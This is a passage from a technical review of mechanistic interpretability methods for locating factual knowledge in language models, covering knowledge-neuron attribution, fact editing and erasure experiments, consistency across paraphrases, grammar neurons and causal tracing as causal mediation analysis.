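where $\mathbf{t}$ is the word embedding of the old object (the vector BERT uses to represent that word) and $\mathbf{t'}$ is that of the new one. After changing about four neurons, BERT's top answer differed from the original in 48.5% of cases, and it was the intended new object in 34.4%. The same change to random neurons altered 4.7% of answers and never produced the new object.

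Dai and colleagues measured the side effects of their edits by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the right answers. On other prompts for the same relation, perplexity rose by 8.4 after edits to knowledge neurons and by 10.1 after edits to random ones. On prompts for different relations, it rose by 7.2 and 4.3 respectively, so edits to knowledge neurons did more damage there.

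The 34.4% success rate shows that these neurons give some control over a particular answer, but it is weaker evidence that their original weights contained the fact. BERT scores a word by comparing its embedding with the final hidden state, so any neuron that is active at the mask will promote the new word once its output weights contain eight times that word's embedding. The edit mostly adds something new, so it would work even if $v$ had never contained the old object. Most random neurons fail this test because they are barely active on the prompt. A better control would use equally active neurons with low scores. Later work evaluated edits of this kind on CounterFact, as discussed in the section on rewriting facts.

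For the erasures, Dai and colleagues chose four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set those neurons' output weights to zero.

| Erased relation | Rise in perplexity on that relation | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 107%, from 1,450 to 2,996 | 1% |
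| Citizenship | 37%, from 28.0 to 38.3 | 4% |
| Occupation | 128%, from 2,279 to 5,202 | 4% |
| Work location | 141%, from 58.0 to 140.0 | 10% |

The damage is concentrated on the chosen relation, but "erasing" overstates it. Perplexity on citizenship rose from 28.0 to 38.3, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 3.6% to about 2.6%, so BERT lost only part of what it knew. For place of birth, the typical probability was below 0.1% even before the change, so there was little knowledge to erase. The erasures also used exactly the neurons that the updates excluded, those shared by many facts, so the erasures' success is evidence about relations and not about single facts.

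### Adapting the score to other languages and architectures

BERT-base has one blank to fill and a simple MLP. Applying the method to a GPT model requires choosing a position, and the reimplementation described above uses the last token of the prompt. When the answer has several tokens, it computes the integrated gradients once per token and averages them.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, changed the baseline from zero to the neuron's activation when one word of the prompt is replaced, with a mask symbol for BERT-type models or an end-of-text symbol for GPT-type models. Their method does this for each word in turn and sums the scores. Each word's score measures what the neuron adds because that word is present, rather than what it adds compared with being off. They tested the method on multilingual versions of BERT and GPT. Because scores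 vary a lot between languages, they set a separate threshold for each one, and they call a neuron language-independent if it passes in all of them. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) compared published localization methods and adopted this one as the most precise.

The same paper searches for "degenerate" knowledge neurons, meaning groups in which the model needs at least one member to be active. Testing every group would take exponentially many runs, so the search covers only pairs. It keeps a pair if zeroing either neuron hardly changes the answer's probability but zeroing both lowers it substantially. This resembles the OR gate from the first section, and Chen, Cao and colleagues conclude that both neurons store the same fact. But two neurons that contribute different evidence can produce a similar pattern. Suppose each adds 2 to the input of a sigmoid, for a total of 4. The probability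 is 0.98 with both, 0.88 with one, and 0.50 with neither. Zeroing one neuron lowers the probability by 0.10 and zeroing the other as well lowers it by a further 0.38, even though neither duplicates the other.

In the gated MLPs of newer models such as Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of a linear part $f$ and a gate $g$, and the score can be computed by scaling either one. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, apply the integral to $f$ because they found that this identified better neurons than using $g$. However, their formulas give the same score for both, since scaling either factor from zero while the other stays fixed scales the product in the same way. The difference they observed may come from their code, which might, for example, scale the gate before its nonlinearity.

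### Answers longer than one word

Chen, Dejl and Toni also wanted to handle answers that are a sentence or longer. They turn each question into a multiple-choice question, with wrong options drawn from the same field, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of its answer. The probability of one token then stands for the whole answer. To keep the letter from dominating the result, they use several templates and shuffle the options.

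Shuffling was not enough, because many high-scoring neurons turned out to promote option letters or common words such as "and" and "the". They therefore multiply each score by a factor that shrinks as the neuron appears for more questions:

$$\log \frac{\text{number of questions}}{\text{number of questions that select the neuron} + 1}$$

Search engines use nearly the same formula to give less weight to common words. Finally, they remove neurons that appear for more than a set share of questions.

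They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with 552 high-school exam questions in six subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. They divided the average change in the right answer's probability on the question itself by the change on questions from unrelated fields. When they zeroed neurons chosen by an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, the ratio was 1.0 for the exam questions, so the neurons affected unrelated questions just as much. The full method reached 5.6. For the language set, the adapted method scored 1.8 and the full method 36.0. If they left the common neurons in, the full method's ratios fell to 1.8 for the exam questions and 8.5 for the language set, so most of the improvement comes from discarding neurons that contribute to all kinds of questions. Even the high ratios don't show that a neuron is specific to one fact, because the unrelated questions came from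 other fields. A neuron that affects all chemistry questions, or all Japanese text, would also score well.

A multiple-choice prompt already contains the correct answer, so the model only has to select it. The neurons that matter for choosing an option may not be the ones that would produce the answer without options.

### Cheaper scores and harder questions

Integrated gradients require repeated forward and backward passes, which take a lot of compute in large models. Llama-7B, for example, has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, or over 350,000 in total. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a score that avoids these repeated passes and compares it with seven others by zeroing the weights of the ten MLP neurons each method ranks highest for each sentence. With the new score, the correct word's average probability fell from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B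 and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large, a larger drop than with any other method. Zhao and colleagues suggest another way to reduce the computation. They find that the output often changes almost linearly with a neuron's activation, so a single gradient often gives nearly the same result as the integral.

Other researchers have used the integral beyond facts and MLP layers. *Truth Neurons* (2025) applies it to attention layers as well as MLP layers, to look for neurons that help a model tell true statements from false ones. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses the same 20-step formula on image classifiers.

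One of the more demanding tests uses questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" To answer, a model has to connect the car to General Motors and then General Motors to its chairperson. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) uses simple questions to find the neurons for each fact, then changes those neurons while the model answers the combined question. The table shows how many previously correct answers became wrong after the neurons were zeroed.

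| Neurons set to zero | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact's neurons | 32.3% | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Second fact's neurons | 46.7% | 50.8% | 53.0% |
| Both sets | 77.3% | 63.9% | 91.6% |
| As many random neurons as in both sets | 9.0% | 25.5% | 3.7% |

Amplifying both sets also corrected 31% to 38% of the previously wrong answers, against 1% to 18% for random neurons. These results are stronger than the original zeroing experiment in one respect, because the combined questions weren't used to select the neurons. The first row is especially useful because the first fact's object, General Motors, isn't the final answer, so its neurons can't matter merely because they promote the word the model has to produce. They might still be involved in every fact about General Motors, or do general processing that the model needs to answer well. Random neurons are a weak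 check on the second possibility, because many of them do little on any given prompt. Zeroing the neurons selected for an unrelated fact would be a better test.

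## Whether the neurons found belong to the fact

If a few neurons hold a fact, the same neurons should matter for every wording of it, they should differ from the neurons behind predictions unrelated to facts, and changing them should change the answer. The BERT experiments of Dai and colleagues left doubt about all three. Their search kept only neurons that recur across wordings, so the final list can't show how much the neurons differ from one wording to another. They ran the search only on facts, so they couldn't check whether other predictions rely on the same neurons. When they zeroed the neurons, the right answer kept most of its probability.

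### Comparing the neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, dropped the filter across wordings. They scored the neurons separately for each ParaRel prompt, kept those above a cut-off, and compared the lists for prompts that state the same fact. If $N_i$ is the set of neurons for wording $i$, the fact's consistency score is

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } N_i}{\text{number of neurons in at least one } N_i}$$

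Suppose three wordings of (Space Needle, located in, Seattle) give the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Two of the six distinct neurons, a and b, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. A stricter score that counts only neurons found for every wording would be 1/6. Chen and colleagues chose the lenient version to allow for errors in the search.

They called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. The table shows the share of inconsistent facts under each of three attribution methods: that of Dai and colleagues, a variant called sequential integrated gradients, and the group's own variant from the previous section.

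| Model | Dai and colleagues | Sequential | Own variant | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 61% | 60% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 84% | 85% | 82% | 77% |

Even the facts above the cut-off averaged only 0.16 to 0.19 in Llama 3, so more than four in five of their neurons appeared for just one wording.

These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off. When Chen and colleagues let a standard algorithm choose it, the share on which all three methods agree rose to 53% in GPT-2 and 70% in Llama 2, and fell to 70% in Llama 3. They also found some inconsistent facts at every cut-off they tried from 0.04 to 0.80, which shows that such facts exist but not how common they are. They report a very large statistical difference between the two groups' scores, but this was inevitable because they used those scores to form the groups.

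The score can also be low when some neurons appear for every wording. Suppose nine wordings each give four neurons, two shared by all nine wordings and two unique to that wording. That makes 20 different neurons and a score of 2/20, right at the cut-off, even though half of every list is identical. With one shared neuron instead of two, the score is 1/28, or about 0.04.

Noise in the attribution scores biases the result in the same direction. A neuron whose score is always close to the cut-off will appear in some lists and not others, even if its contribution hardly changes. Agreement between the three methods doesn't rule this out, since all of them are forms of integrated gradients and may make the same errors. A useful baseline would be the overlap between the neurons found for different facts stated with the same template. If that overlap were larger than the overlap between two wordings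 of one fact, the neurons found would depend more on the template than on the fact.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) found a similar result using causal tracing, a method that doesn't use gradients and is explained in the next section. The most important layer for "Seattle" was layer 18 in the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and layer 14 in "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". For three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, the most important layers were 12, 16 and 20.

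### Erasing one wording's neurons

Better evidence comes from an experiment that used the consistency score only to sort the facts into consistent and inconsistent ones. Chen and colleagues set the output weights of selected neurons to zero, then counted how often the model lost the right answer, both for the wording that had supplied the neurons and for other wordings of the fact. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

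| Neurons erased | Facts | Answer lost, same wording | Answer lost, other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording's | Consistent | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
| One wording's | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| All wordings' | Consistent | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| All wordings' | Inconsistent | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores | Inconsistent | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

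Erasing the neurons listed for one wording did almost as much damage under other wordings when the fact was consistent, but hardly any when it was inconsistent, so the consistency score does track a real difference. The result for inconsistent facts also weakens the idea of a hidden core, because a core that contributed most to recalling the fact would be on every wording's list, and erasing any one list would damage the other wordings too.

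Erasing the neurons for every wording of an inconsistent fact did affect the other wordings, but it also changed half of the unrelated answers and roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, so some of the lost answers may be due to general damage to the model. In every row, the model still answered the original prompt correctly at least about two thirds of the time, so even the neurons found for one exact prompt usually weren't necessary for its answer.

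For the test in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues ranked each neuron by 0.7 times its average score across wordings minus 0.3 times the standard deviation of those scores. Erasing the top neurons in this ranking removed answers to other wordings 30% of the time, the same rate as for consistent facts, and did little damage elsewhere. Many "inconsistent" facts seem to have neurons that matter across wordings after all. These neurons probably score moderately on every prompt, so a separate cut-off for each prompt tends to miss them.

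### Do neurons belong to queries?

Chen and colleagues go further and propose query localization, in which the neurons for many facts belong to the query, meaning one particular wording, and attention selects which neurons the model uses. In their examples, (Suleiman I, position, Shah) is a consistent fact and (Christoph Ahlhaus, position, mayor) is an inconsistent one. They speculate that facts become consistent when a model has learned them well.

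To test the link to queries, they suppressed or amplified different sets of neurons while the model answered one prompt. Changing the neurons found with that prompt had a large effect on the answer's probability. For inconsistent facts, changing the neurons found with other wordings of the prompt had a much smaller effect.

Chen and colleagues looked for tokens that receive an unusually large share of a head's attention, then weakened or strengthened that attention. Weakening it lowered the activation of the prompt's own knowledge neurons and the probability of the answer. Neurons found for other wordings and random neurons changed little. The researchers take this as evidence that attention picks out the right neurons.

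The experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, but almost everything late in a transformer does. A neuron that responds to the subject will activate less if attention brings it less information about the subject. This would happen whether attention chooses between several stores of the fact or delivers the input to a single store. A more direct test would copy the attention output from a run on one wording into a run on another and check whether the active neurons switch to those of the first wording.

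The neurons could also respond to the subject rather than to the fact or the query. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) examines this by keeping the subject fixed and varying what the prompt asks about it, as a later section describes.

### The same search finds neurons for grammar

Even if the neurons stayed the same across wordings, this wouldn't make them specific to facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran the search of Dai and colleagues on grammar. They used BLiMP, a collection of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They took 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those" and put each into 1,000 sentences, which served as its paraphrases.

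In BERT, the search found one neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and another for 75% to 93% of combinations with "this" or "that". It found neither neuron for combinations of the opposite grammatical number. Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these", "those" and other plural words that hadn't been part of the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". It also made most singular words more likely. Silencing the singular neuron had a similar but weaker effect in the other direction.

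The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one, as "scattered rioting" shows. "Any", "all" and "unified" changed slightly as well. Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, not the rule of grammar. However, "scattered" is more likely before a plural noun, so a model that predicts text should make it more likely there. The side effect shows that the neuron isn't devoted to the rule, but BERT could still have the rule and the neuron could still help apply it.

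Niu and colleagues also compared how localized grammar and facts are. One of their measures avoids the cut-offs of the original search. They scale the attribution scores for each of $n$ prompts to a vector of length one, put the vectors side by side in a matrix, and compute

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if all prompts have the same pattern of scores and 0 if the patterns are completely unrelated. For two prompts with positively related patterns, it is just the cosine similarity between them. The table gives the range of this measure over sets of grammar prompts and over ParaRel relations, along with the average number of neurons that pass the initial 70% threshold.

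| Model | Neurons, grammar | Neurons, facts | $R^2$, grammar | $R^2$, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.9–9.8 | 0.2–29.0 | 0.55–0.67 | 0.21–0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.1–1.3 | 1.5–42.1 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.27–0.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.4–4.9 | 0.04–18.1 | 0.24–0.48 | 0.16–0.80 |

In BERT and Llama 2, the values for grammar fall within the range for facts, as Niu and colleagues say. In GPT-2, however, every relation has more consistent neurons than any of the grammar sets. That comparison includes only four grammar sets, because in the others the word to predict comes before the noun, which GPT-2 hasn't yet read. The ranges are also safer to use than the figures for single relations, because many neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 are probably next to the wrong relation in the published table. The counts are sorted as text rather than by size, and so are the relation codes beside them.

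Both kinds of neurons are mostly in BERT's top layers. This is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because scoring at the masked position favours those layers for any prediction.

The grammar results show that the search finds influential neurons for whatever a researcher asks the model to predict, and that the label "knowledge" comes from the choice of prompts. They don't refute the idea that neurons store facts. *GKnow* (2026) reports a similar result within the topic of gender, where the 100 highest-scoring neurons for prompts about factual gender overlapped heavily with those for prompts about gender stereotypes.

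Balogh (2026) goes further in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, these neurons don't store facts at all. On 20 factual prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 by integrated gradients for 16 to 19 of the prompts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh found that many of these neurons promote common words such as "the" and "in", so zeroing them reduces competition with the factual answer. Balogh argues that a high integrated gradients score shows that a neuron influences the answer, not that it stores the fact.

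The distinction is sound, but the experiment covers only one layer of a small model. Its result is also odd, because silencing neurons with high positive scores should usually lower the answer's probability. The ranking may have included neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues discard in their search. In BERT, facts with different relations also shared almost no selected neurons, so neurons used for every prompt can't explain the original results.

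### How often the answer changes

Suppressing a neuron can shift probabilities without changing which word the model prefers. When Niu and colleagues suppressed BERT's neurons for grammatical number, they overturned 5.2% of its choices on the set of sentences with the largest change, where accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and 2.0% to 2.7% on three other sets. Suppressing the neurons for subject-verb agreement had a smaller effect in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

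For facts, they quote a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, who measured how often an edit to knowledge neurons made the model give the new answer. The rate depended on the model and the test set:

| Test set | T5-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 47.86% | 1.66% |
| ZsRE | 22.51% | 11.34% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. These patterns link words to the contexts where they tend to appear. As evidence, they cite the low success rates, the side effects, causal traces that vary between prompts, and edits that don't carry over to reversed or reworded facts. Later sections discuss the last two.

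One reply is that a neuron can be a partial cause of the model's choice even if silencing it doesn't overturn that choice. The share of overturned choices depends on how strongly the model initially preferred the right word. Suppose BERT gives "those", the right word, a probability of 40% and "that" 1%. If silencing a neuron changes these to 20% and 2%, the odds in favor of "those" fall by a factor of four, from 40 to 1 to 10 to 1. BERT still chooses "those", so this counts as a failure to change the answer.

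This reply answers the claim that the neurons do nothing important, but it doesn't support the claim that two to five neurons hold a fact. If those neurons were the fact's only store, erasing them should remove the answer, and it usually doesn't. The success rates for edits are harder to interpret. As the previous section explained, these edits mostly add the new object to the output weights, so an edit may fail only because the addition was too weak, not because the old fact was stored elsewhere.

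The conclusion about whole MLP layers is stronger than these experiments can support. They changed a few neurons out of tens or hundreds of thousands, so the fact could still be in the MLP weights, spread over many more neurons. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues expect a model that knows a fact to apply it consistently, for example in both directions. Weights that produce "Ottawa" after "The capital of Canada is" might fail that standard, but they would still link Canada to Ottawa, which is what a search for the stored fact is meant to find.

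### Several sets of neurons for one fact

An answer could also survive because the model has backup neurons. The previous section described a search for pairs of neurons that can stand in for each other, but the idea also applies to larger sets. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Silencing neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, as does silencing neurons 3, 4 and 5, but silencing all five removes much of the answer's probability. They call such neurons degenerate, a term from biology, rather than redundant, because each set may also support other facts, so deleting it could do harm.

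Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the search to sets of any size. They treated two knowledge neurons as close if strong weights connect them, and gradually raised the distance at which neurons count as one cluster. They kept clusters that stayed unchanged over a wide range of distances, if activating the cluster alone made the right answer probable enough. Each remaining cluster is supposed to be able to express the fact on its own.

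In GPT-2, silencing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while silencing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. The pairs found by the earlier search had little effect in the same comparison. Silencing one neuron of a pair raised the probability by 0.8%, and silencing both lowered it by only 0.9%.

As the previous section showed, two neurons with separate contributions can look like backups because of the shape of the sigmoid curve. This is less likely to explain the larger sets. Chen and colleagues found that, for facts with seven clusters, silencing some of them lowered the probability by 7.8% on average, and silencing all seven lowered it by 61%. If the seven made equal, separate contributions to the input of a sigmoid, and removing them all took the probability from 0.98 to 0.38 (also a 61% drop), then removing between one and six would lower it by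 about 16% to 18% on average, roughly twice the measured drop. However, part of the pattern comes from the search method, which had already rejected clusters that couldn't produce the answer alone.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. These neurons overlapped more with the degenerate neurons than with knowledge neurons in general or with random ones. But training adjusts a neuron's output weights in proportion to its activation, so neurons that are strongly active on a prompt tend to change more when a model trains on it, whatever their weights held before. The overlap could therefore arise even if new facts are not stored where old ones were.

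Degeneracy would explain why silencing a small set of neurons so rarely changes an answer. It also makes the storage claim harder to test, because a researcher can treat a lost answer as evidence of storage and attribute an unchanged answer to a backup. A fairer test would silence every set found for a fact, then check that the model loses the answer under new wordings but still answers correctly about neighbouring subjects. The closest experiment so far erased the neurons found for all wordings of a fact in Llama 3. For inconsistent facts, it removed the answer in 36% to 40% of cases and changed half of the unrelated answers.

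## Causal mediation analysis and the causal tracing procedure

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies causal mediation analysis, a way of separating the routes by which a cause affects an outcome. It compares an activation with the one the model produces when noise hides the subject's name, so the difference reflects how the activation depends on that subject. Zeroing a neuron instead compares its ordinary activation with zero, whatever fact the prompt is about. Causal tracing also covers hidden states and layer outputs at every token, including the subject's tokens, which the BERT search for knowledge neurons left out.

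### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Pearl (2001) uses this example in *Direct and Indirect Effects* to define the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin. The recovery rates below are invented.

| | Aspirin intake as without the drug | Aspirin intake as with the drug |
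|---|---|---|
| Patients don't take the drug | 40% | 50% |
| Patients take the drug | 55% | 70% |

The total effect is the difference between ordinary treatment and no treatment, or 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug, or 55% − 40% = 15 points. The natural indirect effect is the change if nobody took the drug but each patient took as much aspirin as they would have with it, or 50% − 40% = 10 points.

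Write $x^*$ for no drug, $x$ for the drug, $Z$ for aspirin intake and $Y$ for recovery. $Z_x$ is then the amount of aspirin a patient takes with the drug, and the three definitions are

$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$NDE = E[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$NIE = E[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to 25 points here, less than the total of 30, because the drug and the aspirin work better together. Pearl proves that the two effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but in other models they may not. In an extreme case, a patient takes aspirin only when taking the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is then zero, and if aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment cures the patient.

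In a clinical trial, researchers cannot observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if given the drug, so they need extra assumptions to estimate these effects. With a language model, an experimenter can run the same model on both inputs, save the activations from one run and copy any of them into the other.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied Pearl's definitions to gender bias in language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by that of "she". In their worked example, the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about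 93.

To measure a component's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that component to the value it takes when the word is "man". To measure its direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the component at its value for "nurse".

They found that the effects were sparse. On sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, changing 10 of GPT2-small's 144 attention heads had as much effect as changing all of them. On 2,873 prompts about professions, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. These "neurons" are coordinates of the hidden state at the profession word, not MLP neurons.

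Both results are weaker evidence of concentration than they seem. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the total while the effects of the rest partly cancel out. Of the selected neurons, 57% were in the word's embedding or in the first layer. GPT2-small has 768 coordinates in the embedding and 768 after each of its 12 layers. Replacing the embedding's coordinates with those for "man" is the same as typing "man", so these coordinates, about 8% of the total, are guaranteed to reproduce the full effect. Finding that 4% were enough is therefore little evidence of where the model links nurses with women.

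Small individual effects can also combine into a large one. In GPT2-small, the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was within about 11% of the joint effect in every GPT-2 model.

### The three runs of causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used the same kind of analysis for facts, but they damaged the subject's name instead of replacing it with another word. The procedure for one prompt is:

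1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt, save all its hidden states, and record the probability of the correct object, $P(o)$.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the same prompt again, but add random Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. Record the new probability, $P_*(o)$.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer, replace the hidden state with the clean one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual, and record the probability $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o)$.
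4. **Sweep.** Repeat step 3 for every token and layer.

They repeated this with ten samples of noise per prompt and averaged the results over many prompts. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens and GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so one sweep takes 432 restored runs. To trace an MLP or attention layer, the experimenter restores that layer's output instead of the hidden state, usually for several adjacent layers at once. The number of layers restored together is called the restoration window.

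The total effect and the indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ are

$$TE = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad IE = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

These match Pearl's definitions if the noised subject takes the place of "no drug":

| Pearl's term | Drug example | Causal tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference value $x^*$ | No drug | Subject with noise |
| Changed value $x$ | Drug | Subject without noise |
| Mediator $Z$ | Aspirin intake | One hidden state |
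| Outcome $Y$ | Recovery | Probability of the correct object |
| Total effect | Drug minus no drug | Clean run minus corrupted run |
| Natural indirect effect | Aspirin intake changes, drug withheld | Restored run minus corrupted run |
| Natural direct effect | Drug given, aspirin intake unchanged | Clean run with one corrupted state, minus corrupted run |

Meng and colleagues did not use the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative.

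In the Space Needle example from the first section, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so the total effect is 0.922. Suppose that restoring one hidden state at "le" raises the probability to 0.600 (an invented value). The indirect effect is then 0.600 − 0.001 = 0.599. Hase and colleagues, who published this example, also use a fractional effect, which divides the indirect effect by the total effect:

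$$\frac{0.600 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} = 0.65$$

The two measures weight facts differently. If another fact had probabilities of 0.30 clean, 0.10 corrupted and 0.23 restored, its fractional effect would also be 0.65, but its raw effect would be only 0.13. An average of raw effects therefore depends most on facts that the model predicts confidently. The fractional effect avoids this, but it becomes unstable when the noise hardly changes the answer's probability, because its denominator, the total effect, is then close to zero.

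### Freezing the MLP layers

Restoring a hidden state at "le" also changes everything the model computes from it. The answer might return because later MLP layers at "le" process the restored state, or because attention carries the state's existing contents to other tokens. Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities with a modified trace that severed the path through the MLP layers.

They first saved the MLP outputs at the chosen token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state at that token as before, but held the outputs of later MLP layers there at their saved values. Any remaining effect must have travelled by a route that avoids those MLP computations. Pearl calls this a path-specific effect, in which a change spreads along some paths while the others keep their reference values.

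In the invented example, suppose freezing the MLP outputs lowers the restored probability of "Seattle" from 0.600 to 0.150. The indirect effect falls from 0.599 to 0.149, so about three quarters of the effect depended on the later MLP layers. Meng and colleagues found that the indirect effect dropped sharply for states in the lowest layers and changed little for states in higher layers, as the next section describes.

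The frozen outputs may also cause a drop by adding misleading information that interferes with the restored state, since the model computed them from a noised subject. Meng and colleagues did not see the same pattern when they froze the attention outputs, which makes general disruption a less likely explanation.

Even a genuine drop doesn't identify the weights that store the fact. In the toy network from the first section, where neuron A activates neuron B, restoring the hidden state just before A recovers the answer, but not if both neurons are frozen at zero. Restoring the state between A and B also recovers it, but not if B is frozen. Freezing therefore shows that the answer depends on both neurons' computations, even though only A's weights connect the tower to the city.

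### Restoring a state and corrupting one

Causal tracing restores a clean state in a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call a test of sufficiency. They call the reverse, putting a corrupted state into a clean run, a test of necessity. The two tests can give very different results for the same state. The table adds another invented value, 0.800, to the Space Needle example.

| | State from the corrupted run | State from the clean run |
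|---|---|---|
| Subject with noise | 0.001 | 0.600 (invented) |
| Subject without noise | 0.800 (invented) | 0.923 |

Restoring the state raises the probability by 0.599, but corrupting it lowers the probability by only 0.123, from 0.923 to 0.800. The state can restore most of the answer's probability when the rest of the network lacks information about the subject, but the model mostly doesn't need it when the subject is intact.

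AND and OR circuits are the simplest cases in which the tests disagree. Suppose that the answer depends on component C, which takes input from A and B, and that the noise switches both inputs off.

| How C combines its inputs | Restore only A | Corrupt only A |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | No effect | Answer lost |
| OR: C needs either one | Answer returns | No effect |
| Sum: each contributes part | Answer partly returns | Answer partly lost |

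Pearl's patient is an AND case, since neither the drug nor the aspirin works alone. Restoring components one at a time misses both parts of an AND circuit, and corrupting them one at a time misses both parts of an OR circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head's output, the neuron's output or either word's embedding stops the model from predicting "Prize". When both words are corrupted, restoring the neuron's output recovers the prediction, but restoring the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks information about "Peace". An experimenter who restored only one component at a time would find the neuron but miss the head that supplies it.

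Causal tracing has the same limitation. If the answer depends on contributions from several MLP layers, restoring only one of them may have almost no effect. Meng and colleagues found negligible effects for most single MLP outputs, so they restored ten layers at a time.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both tests and comparing the results. They classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only corrupting finds it, as part of an OR gate if only restoring finds it, and as part of a sum if both do. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined necessary routes with different functions.

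In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure the disagreement as an interaction, defined as the corrupting effect minus the restoring effect. In the Space Needle example, the interaction is 0.123 − 0.599 = −0.476. It is negative for an OR circuit and positive for an AND circuit. They prove that it is zero when the effects of the component and the rest of the network add up, and that its possible size grows with the difference between the two runs.

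Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the restoring and corrupting effects of attention heads. On a task in which GPT-2 small chooses between two names, one head had the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads (2.575), but its corrupting effect (0.294) ranked twelfth. Across tasks and models, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.996, when the two prompts differed in one word's grammatical number, to 0.10, on a task with less similar prompts. Causal tracing adds strong noise to the subject, so its results could also differ a lot from those of a corrupting test, although Vaidvanathan and colleagues did not measure this for facts.

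The sign of the interaction is not enough to identify a circuit. Three heads that earlier work had labelled backups had negative interactions, as expected in an OR circuit. But their effects hardly changed when the researchers disabled the heads they were supposed to back up.

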